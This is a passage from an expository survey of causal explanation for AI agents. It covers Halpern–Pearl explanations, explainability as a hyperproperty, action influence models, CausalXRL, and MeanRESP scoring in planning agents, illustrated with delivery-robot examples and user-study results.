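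A cause can also be insufficient as an explanation. Halpern and Pearl imagine two arsonists who drop matches in a dry forest that burns down only if both matches are lit. Each match is a cause of the fire, but an investigator who hears about one arsonist will look for the accomplice. If lightning could also have started the fire, the explanation is that both arsonists dropped matches. If the investigator already knows that only these two could have started it, she can infer that both did, so no non-trivial explanation is left.

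### The bystander and the robot

Suppose both of the delivery robot's sensors detect an obstacle (context 11). As before, a bystander who knows the equations but sees only the detour considers 11, 10 and 01 possible. These are some of the answers she might get:

| Answer | Result for the bystander |
|---|---|
| C = 1 | non-trivial explanation |
| L = 1 | fails EX1(a) in context 11 |
| C = 1 and L = 1 | fails EX2, because C = 1 is enough |
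| C = 0 and L = 1 | non-trivial explanation, but false |
| LA = 1 | non-trivial explanation, but false |

C = 1 holds in contexts 11 and 10 and is an actual cause of the detour in both. Setting C to 1 produces a detour in all three contexts, so EX1(b) holds too. EX4 holds because in context 01 the robot detours even though the camera detected nothing.

L = 1 would also guarantee the detour, but in context 11 it is neither a cause nor part of one. An answer that cites the lidar's detection must therefore add that the camera detected nothing.

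The last two answers meet every condition even though neither is true in context 11. The definition refers only to what the hearer considers possible, so it cannot distinguish the right answer from a wrong one that fits everything she knows. Halpern and Pearl note that one can add a requirement that the explanation be true in the actual context. Explanations of an agent's behaviour need this requirement, because without it a plausible but false account involving the lidar would satisfy the definition as well as the true one involving the camera.

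If a lamp on the robot shows that the camera alarm is on, only 10 and 11 remain possible. C = 1 still meets the first four conditions but fails EX4, so it is now a trivial explanation. The lidar's reading can't explain the detour to this bystander either, because it made no difference to the detour in 10 or 11.

The original bystander would get a different result for the robot that reads both sensors at once. In context 11, each detection is part of the cause, which is enough for EX1(a), so C = 1 and L = 1 are both explanations. The two robots detour in exactly the same contexts, but "the lidar saw something" explains only this robot's detour.

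### Explainability as a requirement on a system

A designer may want to guarantee that whenever a system makes a certain kind of decision, the people affected can work out why. In *Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner and Siber express such guarantees in a logic that combines time, knowledge and counterfactual conditionals. A hyperproperty is a property we can assess only by comparing several possible runs of a system. Explainability is a hyperproperty because what a person knows depends on which other runs would have looked the same to her.

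In this logic, "always φ" means φ holds at every step of a run. Kφ means a certain person knows φ. She knows φ when it holds at the current step of every run that would have looked the same to her so far. This assumes she remembers everything she has observed and keeps count of the steps. Conditionals follow Lewis's approach, with closeness measured between whole runs.

The main example is a simplified hiring system. In each round, a recruiter chooses a preferred specialism (accounting, sales or IT) and a preferred gender. At the same time, an applicant applies with a specialism and gender of her own, and she gets an offer if both match. Finkbeiner and Siber call their main requirement internal counterfactual explainability:

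always (no offer → for some attributes α and β, K(if she had applied with α and β, she would have got an offer))

A weaker requirement puts "for some" inside the knowledge operator:

always (no offer → K(for some attributes α and β, if she had applied with α and β, she would have got an offer))

The first requires that she know which attributes would have succeeded, while the second requires only that she know that some would have.

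In the unexplainable version of the system, the applicant sees only her own attributes and whether she got an offer. Suppose she applies as a woman in IT when the recruiter wants a woman in sales. She would have got an offer if she had applied in sales. But she would have seen the same thing if the recruiter had wanted a woman in accounting, and then applying in sales would have failed too. Whichever attributes we pick, she cannot rule out that the recruiter wanted different ones. She does know that some application would have matched, because she could have chosen any combination, so the system meets the weaker requirement but not the main one.

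In the explainable version, the applicant sees the recruiter's preference after the decision. The recruiter now has the same preference in every run that looks the same to her, so she knows that applying in sales would have succeeded. This does not improve her chances in the next round, because the recruiter may then want something else.

The main requirement can fail even when the applicant sees everything. If she cannot qualify in accounting and the recruiter wants an accountant, nothing she could have done would have got her an offer. She still knows that she would have received one if the recruiter had wanted her specialism. Finkbeiner and Siber therefore define a more general requirement that also allows explanations in terms of the recruiter's choices.

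They also let each person have a separate measure of closeness. An applicant may want only explanations she can act on, so her measure can exclude runs in which her gender is different. If gender was the only mismatch, the explainable system then fails the main requirement for her, while a recruiter whose measure includes those runs knows that she would have received the offer if her gender had been different. But an applicant who suspects discrimination needs the explanation that her own measure excludes, and a system that offers only advice she can act on would not give it to her.

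The choice of requirement also matters for the robot. Without any lamp, the bystander already knows that it would have gone straight on if neither sensor had detected anything, because this is true in all three of her contexts. To exclude such broad answers, Finkbeiner and Siber suggest also requiring that no part of the supposed change would have been enough. With a lamp for the camera alarm, the bystander always knows an actual cause of a detour, which is the camera's detection if the lamp is on and the lidar's if it is off. But when the lamp is on, she still does not know the smallest change in the readings that would have kept the robot on its course, which is C = 0 in context 10 and C = 0 with L = 0 in context 11. With a second lamp that shows the lidar's reading, she would know which.

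### Checking the requirement by computer

Finkbeiner and Siber prove that model checking is decidable for their logic, which means an algorithm can always determine correctly whether a system meets a requirement. They translate each requirement into a first-order logic about moments in runs, which can express that one moment comes before another and that two moments occur at the same step of different runs. "She knows φ" becomes "φ holds at this step of every run in which she has made the same observations at every step so far". A conditional becomes "some run satisfies the 'if' part, and every run at least as close that also satisfies the 'if' part satisfies the 'then' part". Earlier work had shown how to check statements in this first-order logic.

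The proof assumes that the system has finitely many states. There can still be infinitely many runs, each infinitely long, as long as a finite graph of states and transitions generates them all. Someone must specify this graph, what each person can observe, and the measure of closeness. This is realistic for a hiring procedure written as rules, but a learned policy that takes a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. Analysing such a policy would require a much simpler model of it, and the guarantee would apply to the real agent only if that model was accurate enough.

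The computation can also take extremely long. Its worst-case running time is a tower of exponentials, which gets taller as knowledge operators and conditionals are nested more deeply. Finkbeiner and Siber say that this is no worse than for logics of knowledge and time alone, and that the requirements that interest them have little nesting.

### How much to reveal

The recruiter's preference might be confidential, and revealing more about a decision can expose other people's information. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025) study this conflict in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, using a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at each step and the first bidder wins. Suppose bidder 2 bids at the second step, while bidders 1 and 3 wait until the third. Bidder 1 could have won by bidding at the first step, or possibly at the second, when the system would have broken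 the tie at random. In terms of bidder 1's own actions, the cause of the loss is not having bid at either step.

The paper compares three versions of the auction:

| Version | What bidder 1 sees besides the opening and closing, their own bids and whether they won | Knows why they lost? | Bidder 2's bids stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | nothing | no | yes |
| Public | everyone's bids | yes | no |
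| Explained | a signal when the first bid arrives | yes | yes |

In the blind auction, bidder 1 can't tell whether the winning bid came at the first step or the second, so it doesn't know whether bidding at the second step could have helped. From the signal, bidder 1 learns which step it was, but not who made the bid. The winner's identity stays hidden because there are three bidders. With only two, a signal at a step when bidder 1 did not bid would reveal that bidder 2 had. If bidder 1 ties for the first bid and loses, Finkbeiner and colleagues attribute the loss to chance, not to bidder 1's own actions.

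Whenever bidder 1 loses, there must be some X that they know to be the cause. X can be any set of action sequences, and in general no algorithm can check statements that begin "there is a set of runs such that". Finkbeiner and colleagues avoid this problem because their definition gives exactly one cause for each outcome at each moment of a run. The algorithm only has to check that the cause is the same in all the runs that bidder 1 can't tell apart, without searching for X. Their prototype can check explainability and privacy in systems with up to several thousand states.

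### Coming to know a cause

An agent may itself need to find out why something happened, for example to make a better plan after one fails. In *Knowing Why*, Khan and Lespérance (2021) study this in the situation calculus, a logic in which each situation results from a sequence of actions. They build on a definition of cause by Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski that does not use counterfactuals. Under this definition, an action is a cause if it made the effect true and the effect stayed true from then on. Earlier actions are also causes if they brought about the conditions this action needed to be possible and to have its effect.

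In one example, a robot holding a block drops it, quenches it (cools it rapidly, which makes it fragile), quenches a second block, picks up the first and drops it again. At the end, the first block is broken. If the first block was not fragile at the start, it broke on the second drop, and the causes are both drops, the pickup and the quenching of that block. The first drop is a cause because the robot needed an empty gripper to pick the block up again. Quenching the second block is not a cause. If the first block was already fragile at the start, it broke on the first drop, which is the only cause.

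A robot that doesn't know whether the block was fragile at the start therefore doesn't know what caused the break, even though it knows every action it took. It could have found out by checking, at any point between the two drops, whether the block was broken. By the end, the block is broken and fragile in both cases, so inspecting it for either property no longer helps. Similarly, someone who wants to explain an agent's actions afterwards may need records that the agent made along the way.

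In Khan and Lespérance's account, an agent's knowledge can also be an effect. If someone has learned the PIN of a bank card, one can ask which action caused them to know it. *Knowing Why* assumes that each action has a predictable result in a given situation. *Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) drops this assumption by letting the environment respond to each action in ways the agent cannot control and cannot always observe. An agent can then lose knowledge by acting. A robot that knew a block was intact may no longer know this after dropping it. After several drops, it may be unsure which one broke the block. Sensing can again help it learn the cause.

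### Reconciling beliefs about a plan

Two people can disagree about whether a plan is right because they believe different things about the situation. Research on model reconciliation treats an explanation as a change that removes this difference. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a logical account in which a user, whose knowledge is treated as true, helps an agent whose information may be incomplete or false. The explanation is the smallest change to the agent's plan, its beliefs or both that leaves the agent knowing that the plan achieves the goal.

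Suppose the goal is to break an object, and the agent plans to pick it up and drop it. The plan will work because the object is glass, but the agent doesn't know what the object is made of, so it doesn't know that the plan will work. The user can suggest adding a step to check whether the object is glass, or can tell the agent that it is. Another object is metal and not fragile, so dropping it will not break it. The agent must quench it first, which works only on metal. If the agent falsely believes that the object is not metal, the explanation consists of the quenching step, the fact that the object is metal, and the removal of the false belief. If the agent only has to consider success possible and has no opinion about whether the object is metal, the quenching step is enough.

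Like the Halpern–Pearl definition, this gives the hearer a minimal amount of new information, but Belle does not require that information to be a cause. Suppose the delivery robot's owner believes that neither sensor detected anything and cannot understand why the robot detoured in context 11. Correcting his belief about either sensor would be enough for him to conclude that the robot detours. However, if we correct only his belief about the lidar, he will agree with us that the robot detours but wrongly think that the lidar alarm triggered the detour.

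Belle also assumes that the agent and the user disagree only about the initial facts, not about how actions work. This excludes a common difficulty with learning agents, whose users may know every relevant fact about the street and still misunderstand how the agent responds to it.

### When the hearer's knowledge is uncertain

One objection to all these accounts is that the designer of an explanation system rarely knows what the person asking knows. One reply is that the designer can assume the person knows very little. EX1(a) and EX1(b) must hold in every context in E, so an answer that meets them for a poorly informed person also meets them for anyone who can rule out more contexts. A better-informed person may find the answer too long or already know it, but a true answer will not mislead her about the cause.

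Overestimating the hearer's knowledge is riskier. If we wrongly assume that the robot's bystander knows only one sensor detected something, we will accept L = 1 as an explanation. But she still considers context 11 possible, where the lidar's detection was not a cause.

Another reply uses probabilities. Halpern and Pearl call X = x a partial explanation if it fails to be a cause in some of the contexts where it holds. Its goodness is the probability, given X = x, that it is a cause in the actual context. In their example, Victoria has a tan. Her trip to the Canary Islands does not fully explain it, because she may have had bad weather there and used a tanning salon. If the probability that it was sunny, given her trip and her tan, is 0.9, the trip is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9.

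Suppose the robot's bystander gives context 11 a probability of 0.8, and contexts 10 and 01 a probability of 0.1 each. L = 1 then has a goodness of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. C = 1 and LA = 1 both have a goodness of 1, but C = 1 has a probability of 0.9 and LA = 1 has a probability of 0.1.

An explanation can have high goodness and high probability but tell the hearer almost nothing. "There was oxygen" is such an explanation of a forest fire if the investigator is already almost certain of it. Halpern and Pearl therefore also measure explanatory power, which is roughly how strongly one would have expected the fact to cause the outcome before observing it. Oxygen has little explanatory power for the fire, and a falling barometer has none for rain because it doesn't cause rain. Halpern and Pearl give no rule for weighing the three measures against one another. The probabilities also describe the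 hearer's beliefs, so using them requires more information about the hearer, although a designer might estimate them for a typical user.

The hearer may also be unsure how the system works. In Halpern and Pearl's general definition, an epistemic state consists of pairs of a causal model and a context, and an explanation can include a statement about the model. This definition covers the person who knew about Mr Johansson's job but not about the effects of asbestos. Similarly, someone who can see the robot's lamp but doesn't know what it means needs to hear that the camera alarm makes the robot turn.

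Finkbeiner and Siber work out what a person could know from what the system lets her observe, rather than guessing at her beliefs. This is easier for a designer to specify, but real people can know less or more than the calculation suggests. An applicant may forget what she saw or not draw the right conclusion from it, so a system can pass the check and still leave her puzzled. She may also learn things from other applicants, which could help her understand a rejection but also defeat a privacy guarantee.

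## Causal models of the agent's environment

One way to get a causal model for a trained agent is to model its environment rather than its neural network. People already have names for the variables, such as the soldiers and buildings in a game, and training produces plenty of data about how the agent's actions change them. Madumal and colleagues began this line of work with the action influence model, a causal model in which each arrow is labeled with the action that activates it.

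### The action influence model

In an action influence model, each endogenous variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it, rather than a single equation, and each equation applies only when the agent takes the corresponding action. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent rewards.

The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build a base and attack each other. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines or attack. The model has nine variables. The number of workers affects the number of supply depots, but only when the agent builds one. The numbers of depots and barracks affect the number of allied units, but only when the agent trains marines. When the agent attacks, the number of allied units affects the numbers of enemy units and buildings it destroys, which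 are the reward variables.

Madumal and colleagues drew the arrows by hand and fitted the equations by regression. During training, the agent records the state, action, reward and next state at each step. The program repeatedly draws a random batch of these records and uses each one to update only the equations for its action. A record of building a depot, for example, updates the equation that predicts the number of depots from the number of workers. The equations are approximate, but Madumal and colleagues argue that they are good enough to explain particular actions, and that deciding which way the arrows point is much easier than learning a full model of the game.

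### Supply depots or barracks

If the agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why, the program gives every variable its current value and follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. The chain runs from supply depots to allied units, then to destroyed enemy units and buildings. A long chain could overwhelm the listener, so the program shortens it to the first and last links, which give the immediate reason for the action and its goal. This chain is short enough to include in full. The method assumes nothing about what the listener already knows.

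If the person asks why the agent built a supply depot and not barracks, the program compares the causal chains for the two actions. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and 22 allied units. The program works out the conditions under which, according to the model, barracks would have been the right choice. These differ from the actual conditions only in having three depots instead of one. Following Lipton's Difference Condition, the answer mentions only this difference. It says that building a depot was more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

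This is less strict than finding an actual cause, since the program follows arrows and does not search for witnesses. The words "more desirable" also come from a fixed sentence template, and the definitions never compare the returns the agent learned to expect from the two actions.

### Can people predict the agent better?

Madumal and colleagues first tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. Their program uses each equation to predict a variable's next value, then picks the action whose equation gives the largest difference from the current value, on the assumption that the agent will try to follow the optimal policy. With linear regression, its predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II. They were right about 57% of the time in BipedalWalker, a simulated walking robot whose continuous actions the model cannot handle well. Madumal and colleagues do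 not report how often always guessing the agent's most common action would be right, so these figures are hard to judge.

The researchers then divided 120 people evenly into four groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing, and those who received explanations could ask "why?" or "why not?" about its actions. Everyone then predicted what the agent would do next in eight new clips. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one, and a wrong prediction earned none.

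| Explanations | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, and the group without explanations barely did better. The causal group scored significantly higher than each of the bottom two groups, but the group with more detailed explanations did not. The means hardly changed when "I don't know" earned nothing, and from those figures we can calculate that participants made about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with causal explanations and 4.2 with none.

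Participants also found the causal explanations more complete and satisfying than those that only listed variables, but the explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may take more interaction, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

These results do not show whether participants learned about this agent or about the game, because knowing that marines come from barracks helps people predict what any player trying to win will do.

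### The competence assumption

An action influence model has no equation for the agent's choice. Two agents that take the same action in the same state therefore get the same explanation, however they chose the action. The explanation is right only if the agent competently pursues the effects in its causal chain.

Suppose we write a model of this kind for the delivery robot's street. A detour always puts the robot on an open route, going straight on does so only if the pavement is clear, and an open route leads to a delivery. We can compare a robot that has learned to detect obstacles with the badly trained one mentioned earlier, which turns off at every shadow:

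| Pavement | Shadow | Obstacle robot | Shadow robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocked | yes | detour | detour |
| blocked | no | detour | straight on |
| clear | yes | straight on | detour |
| clear | no | straight on | straight on |

In the first row, both robots detour and get the same explanation, which is that the detour leads to an open route and the goal is to deliver the meal. The explanation for not going straight on is that the pavement was blocked, and that the robot would have gone straight on if the pavement had been clear. This is true of the obstacle robot but false of the shadow robot, which would have turned away anyway. In the third row, the shadow robot makes a pointless detour, and the explanation is still that the detour leads to an open route. This is true of the street, but it makes the robot's mistake seem planned.

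Trained agents make mistakes of this kind. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart. The agent received four real measurements, plus eight extra features that revealed the best action during training. Its average return fell from 416 under training conditions to 15 when the extra features became random noise. The survey also presents an explanation method that learns to predict the next state and rates each feature by its influence on the prediction. The method correctly rates the pole's angle and the cart's position above irrelevant variables. But it would do the same for the agent that relied on the extra features, because the physics of the pole is the same whatever controls the cart.

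An agent can also be wrong about what its actions lead to. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) compared a well-trained blackjack agent with one trained on a small, fixed set of past experience. During training, they recorded which future states contributed to the value of each action. The second agent overestimated how often it would go bust after taking a card, so it stopped too early. An explanation based on the real odds would miss this error. They also proved that one cannot, in general, recover such expectations after training. In their example, two routes lead to a reward of 2, so the learned value of 2 does not show which route the agent expects to take.

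Agents that perform poorly are often the ones that most need explaining. *RACCER* (2023), which introduces a method for generating counterfactual explanations, notes that researchers have mostly applied such explanations to fully trained agents, although debugging requires understanding poor ones.

People may also assume an agent is competent without seeing a causal model. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as soon as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. They did not test action influence models, and only one of the four methods they tested beat random guessing across the goals. One method highlighted the parts of the screen that most affected the next action,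 and people shown these highlights most often thought that the agent trained to lose a life was trying to eat dots. When the explanation only described the next action, 255 of 400 answers were "survive" or "eat dots", although these were the right answers only half the time. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is acting sensibly, but say that this needs more research.

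### Adding a model of the policy

In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that the earlier explanations show why an action would be a good idea, not why the agent chose it. They therefore train a decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree predicts the action by checking a few variables in turn, such as whether there are more than two barracks. The answer to "why?" cites variables that the tree checks for this action and that lie on the action's causal chain. For "why not?", the program moves values just past the tree's thresholds until the tree predicts the other action. In one example, an agent with three barracks builds a supply depot, and the program finds that the agent would have built barracks if it had 1.99 of them.

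The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the action influence model in all six test environments:

| Environment | Action influence model, best of three regression methods | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

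This only partly removes the competence assumption. If shadows are among the variables, a tree that imitates the shadow robot will check for them. But a shadow does not affect whether the pavement is open, so it is not on the causal chain from the detour to the delivery. The method therefore omits it from the answer as causally irrelevant, even though the shadow made the robot turn. Someone debugging the robot would do better to read the tree itself.

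The paper's other addition comes from 240 explanations that 30 people wrote about an agent's behaviour. These people often mentioned a later action that the current one would make possible, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. Madumal and colleagues call this later action "distal" and train a second neural network to predict it. An answer can then be that the agent is training marines so that it can attack.

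In a study with 90 people, these distal explanations helped most in a task where participants worked alongside the agent and had to choose their own next action. Participants given distal explanations chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 50% for those given the earlier causal explanations and 46% for those given none. In two other tasks, where participants predicted what the agent would do, distal explanations were better than none but not significantly better than the earlier causal ones. A possible reason is that knowing an agent's next step matters more to someone who has to prepare for it.

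### Learning the graph from experience

Both of these methods need a person to draw the graph. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, infer it from the agent's experience. Their program draws an arrow from a current state or action variable X to a next-state variable Y if X still carries information about Y once we know all the other current variables. A neural network then learns the equations and a weight for how much each state variable matters under a given action. Keeping only the larger weights gives an action influence model for that action. The method also works for continuous actions, such as the throttle settings of a lunar lander.

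In an environment designed to contain misleading correlations, the method recovered the true dependencies with 99.3% accuracy. Analysing the data for each action separately gave 97.0%, and using the weights without first finding the graph gave 90.0%.

To explain an action, the program simulates what the agent will do over the next few steps and traces every path from the current state to the rewards. In one StarCraft II task, the agent gets a reward for each marine it produces. It builds supply depots because barracks require at least one depot, and because the number of depots limits the number of marines.

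The graph for this task has no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money in the game. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not tried building workers often enough for the connection to appear in the data. A person drawing the graph would probably have included the arrow, which would have hidden this gap in the data.

The gap could also have affected the agent's behaviour, because Yu and colleagues trained the policy partly on experience simulated with the same model. In those simulations, extra workers bring in no money, so the agent has less reason to build them. Yu and colleagues argue that using one model for both training and explanation makes the explanations more faithful, and it does make them less likely to cite facts that training never reflected. But the policy is still a separate network and may not choose the actions that score best under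 the model. We can write equations for the choice itself only when an agent plans by computing with the model directly.

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include the policy in their causal analysis. They add random changes to a trained policy's actions, observe the effect on the total reward, and learn a simplified causal model of why the policy succeeds or fails. In tasks that included robot table tennis, this method revealed biases and failure modes.

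### CausalXRL

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, identify two further problems. In games where each side controls many units, an arrow labelled with an action often just restates a rule, such as that attacking units damage the enemy's base. Tests like those Yu and colleagues use to find arrows also become very slow as the number of variables grows. CausalXRL therefore drops the action labels and finds the arrows differently.

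Its main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game on a 16-by-16 grid. Experts choose the variables, which here are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. The program replays games by a trained agent, records how these numbers change, and does the following for every ordered pair of variables:

1. It fits a statistical model that predicts the change in the second variable from the current values of the first and all the others. The model adds up many small decision trees and also estimates its own uncertainty.
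2. It compares the prediction when the first variable is at its average with the prediction when it is one standard deviation higher.
3. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimated effects all have the same sign.

The result is a global graph that summarises all the games. For a single moment in a game, the program uses the same fitted models to produce a local graph, in which each arrow has a sign and a strength. In one example, the agent plays blue and is building barracks while red produces a heavy unit. The local graph has a positive arrow from blue barracks to blue ranged units, and a negative one from blue ranged units to red heavy units. A few steps later, the new barracks produce a ranged unit, which destroys a red heavy unit.

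The data come from the agent's own games, so the arrows reflect both the game's rules and the agent's habits. Ranged units reduce the number of enemy heavy units because of the combat rules. But barracks can produce three types of unit, so the arrow from barracks to ranged units partly reflects what this agent tends to build. CausalXRL can therefore capture an agent's bad habits, which an action influence model leaves out, but its graph does not separate habits from rules. Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as faithful to the policy's behaviour in the recorded games, not as a reconstruction of its internal reasoning.

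The method also assumes that the variables include everything that could influence both of the variables an arrow connects. Zhang and colleagues include elapsed time as a variable so that the program does not link events merely because they happen at the same stage of a game. The unit counts still omit the units' positions, which could matter in combat.

The 95% threshold also affects the graph. In Zhang and colleagues' example, raising it from 90% to 95% removes five arrows, including the one from red barracks to red heavy units, even though only barracks can produce heavy units. A missing arrow is therefore weak evidence that there is no causal connection.

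For a test of prediction, Zhang and colleagues included the agent's action as a variable and predicted it from its direct causes in the local graph. They compared the results with a linear model and a decision tree that could use the whole state. They also timed the construction of the global graph against FCI, the faster of two standard methods based on independence tests:

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | FCI, seconds | CausalXRL, seconds |
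|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 7.4 | 0.5 |

CausalXRL was the most accurate in every environment except CartPole, the simplest. However, the test covered only cases in which the graph contained at least one cause of the action, so the figures do not measure how often CausalXRL finds no explanation.

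Zhang and colleagues also recruited eight people who had each played strategy games for more than seven years. The players watched a game, wrote down the causal connections they noticed and compared them with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, such as how the agent would respond to an enemy that was building heavy units. Each player answered under two conditions. In one, they could see the local graph but could not look back at earlier moments. In the other, they could look back and see SHAP scores for the features, but had no graph.

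All eight answers with the graph were correct, compared with four of eight without it. So four players did better with the graph and none did worse. If the graph made no difference, all four would do better in the same condition by chance about one time in eight. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say it was too small for statistical comparisons.

The players' comments were mostly favourable. One said that finding the two sides' strategies would normally take a lot of time and observation. Another felt more confident predicting the agent's moves from directed arrows than from SHAP scores. A third wanted the global graph to show whether each effect was positive or negative. The same player was puzzled by a local graph in which blue heavy units and blue ranged units each reduced the other, but understood this as a trade-off in what to produce after the experimenter clarified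 it. In the threshold test, both arrows disappear from the global graph at 99%, so the trade-off may be one of the less certain findings.

On a five-point scale, the players rated the local graphs 4.63 for helping them understand the agent and 4.38 for their confidence that it would act as explained. They rated the global graph 4.50 for understanding but only 3.75 for containing enough information. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that such ratings measure users' opinions, not whether an explanation works in practice. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people said they understood an explanation and how often they identified the agent's goal.

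## Causal models of how the decision is computed

Some agents choose actions by calculating with an explicit model of their task. The calculation is a set of equations, so we can treat it as a causal model and ask which inputs produced the action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that plan by solving a Markov decision process. It divides explanation into four steps: identifying the fact and foil, finding the causes, selecting which causes to mention, and putting them into words. The paper's method mainly concerns finding the causes.

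### Two models of the same choice

Nashed and colleagues use two separate causal models. They say that combining them would make the analysis slower and would not help answer any further questions.

In the state-factor model, the features of the current state determine the state, which determines the action. The model takes the policy as given, even if it is a bad one. Rewards and transition probabilities are part of the context, so they cannot be causes. With this model, we can ask what the agent would have done in a different situation.

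The planning model keeps the agent in its current state and covers the calculation that produced the policy. Its variables are the rewards R, the transition probabilities T, the value V of each state, and the chosen actions. Only the discount factor γ is left in the context. Each state's value has this equation:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The agent then takes the action that achieves the maximum. (The equation printed for the action omits the immediate reward, but the accompanying diagram compares complete action values, which include it.) Value iteration, a standard way to solve these equations, starts from a guess at the values and applies the equation repeatedly until they converge. If we intervene on a reward, the values change and the action may change too, which lets us ask what the agent would have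 done if it had planned for a different task.

### A choice with several correct explanations

Suppose a delivery robot plans in this way, with γ = 0.9. It stands at a corner and the pavement ahead is blocked. If it goes straight on, it gets past the obstacle with probability 0.8 and otherwise gets stuck. A detour costs 1 and always leads to a clear side street. From the side street or from beyond the obstacle, the robot delivers the meal on the next step and receives 10. If it is stuck, it receives −10 and the run ends. The two actions are worth:

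- straight on: 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−10)) = 5.4
- detour: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8

The robot therefore detours. If the detour had cost 4, it would have been worth only 5, and the robot would have gone straight on. The table shows this change and some others:

| Change | Straight on | Detour | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.4 | 8 | detour |
| the detour costs 4 | 5.4 | 5 | straight on |
| the robot gets past with probability 0.95 | 8.1 | 8 | straight on |
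| the pavement is clear | 9 | 8 | straight on |
| getting stuck has no penalty | 7.2 | 8 | detour |
| getting stuck has no penalty and the detour costs 2.5 | 7.2 | 6.5 | straight on |

The owner can truthfully be told that the robot detoured because the pavement was blocked, because the penalty for a detour is only 1, or because the robot had a one-in-five chance of getting stuck. All three answers can be true at once, since each depends on what would happen if a different part of the model changed. A passer-by would probably want to hear about the pavement, while an engineer deciding whether to adjust the rewards needs to know about the penalty.

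Removing the penalty for getting stuck would not have changed the choice, so the penalty is not a but-for cause. But if the detour had cost 2.5, the robot would have detoured with the penalty and gone straight on without it. Nashed and colleagues use the original and updated Halpern–Pearl definitions, which allow hypothetical witness values such as this cost. On those definitions, the penalty is a cause of the detour, with degree of responsibility 1/2. On the modified definition, it is not a cause by itself, as long as we consider only penalties, not rewards, for getting stuck. The older definitions are arguably more useful to an engineer here, because they show that the penalty provides a safety margin that would matter if detours cost more.

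In the paper's example, a robot moves around a grid with four goals, each with its own reward, and has to avoid breaking down. At one junction it goes left. When only rewards can be causes, the method identifies the reward of −40 at goal 3, with a score of 0.55, and the reward of 80 at goal 1, with 0.30. When only transition probabilities can be causes, it identifies the uncertain results of going right (0.66) and left (0.56). A third kind of explanation uses future states. The method follows the states that contribute most to the current value and finds that the most influential routes lead to goal 1, although going left is more likely to take the robot to goal 2.

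In another version, the robot receives a reward of 2 for each repair instead of a penalty of 1. It still goes left, but the reward at goal 1 is no longer a cause, because the robot now plans to visit the service point repeatedly to collect the repair reward and will never reach that goal. Nashed and colleagues point out that an explanation like this can expose a badly specified objective.

None of these explanations covers what happened after the action. If the robot goes straight on and gets stuck, the planning model can show why it took the risk, but not why it was unlucky this time.

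### How MeanRESP scores causes

Nashed and colleagues find causes with an algorithm called MeanRESP, short for mean responsibility. For a candidate cause X, which can be one variable or several, it does the following:

1. It picks a set of other variables as witnesses and gives them imagined values.
2. It leaves X at its actual value and checks that the action stays the same when all or any of the witnesses take their imagined values. If the action changes, it discards this choice of witnesses.
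3. It gives X each of its alternative values as well, and counts how many of them change the action.
4. It divides this count by the number of values X can have, and again by one plus the number of witnesses. It then averages the results over all the witness choices of that size, counting discarded ones as zero.

The score is therefore higher if many alternative values would change the action and few other things have to change too. One version of the algorithm uses only the smallest witness sets that work, while another includes sets of every size. Nashed and colleagues see no clear principled reason to prefer either version.

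We can work out the scores by hand for the earlier delivery robot, which has a camera (C) and a lidar (L). When only the camera detects the obstacle (context 10), C = 1 needs no witness, and one of C's two values changes the action, so its score is 1/2. When both sensors detect it (context 11), changing C changes the action only if we also set L = 0. One of the two possible witness values works, and there is one witness, so the score is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

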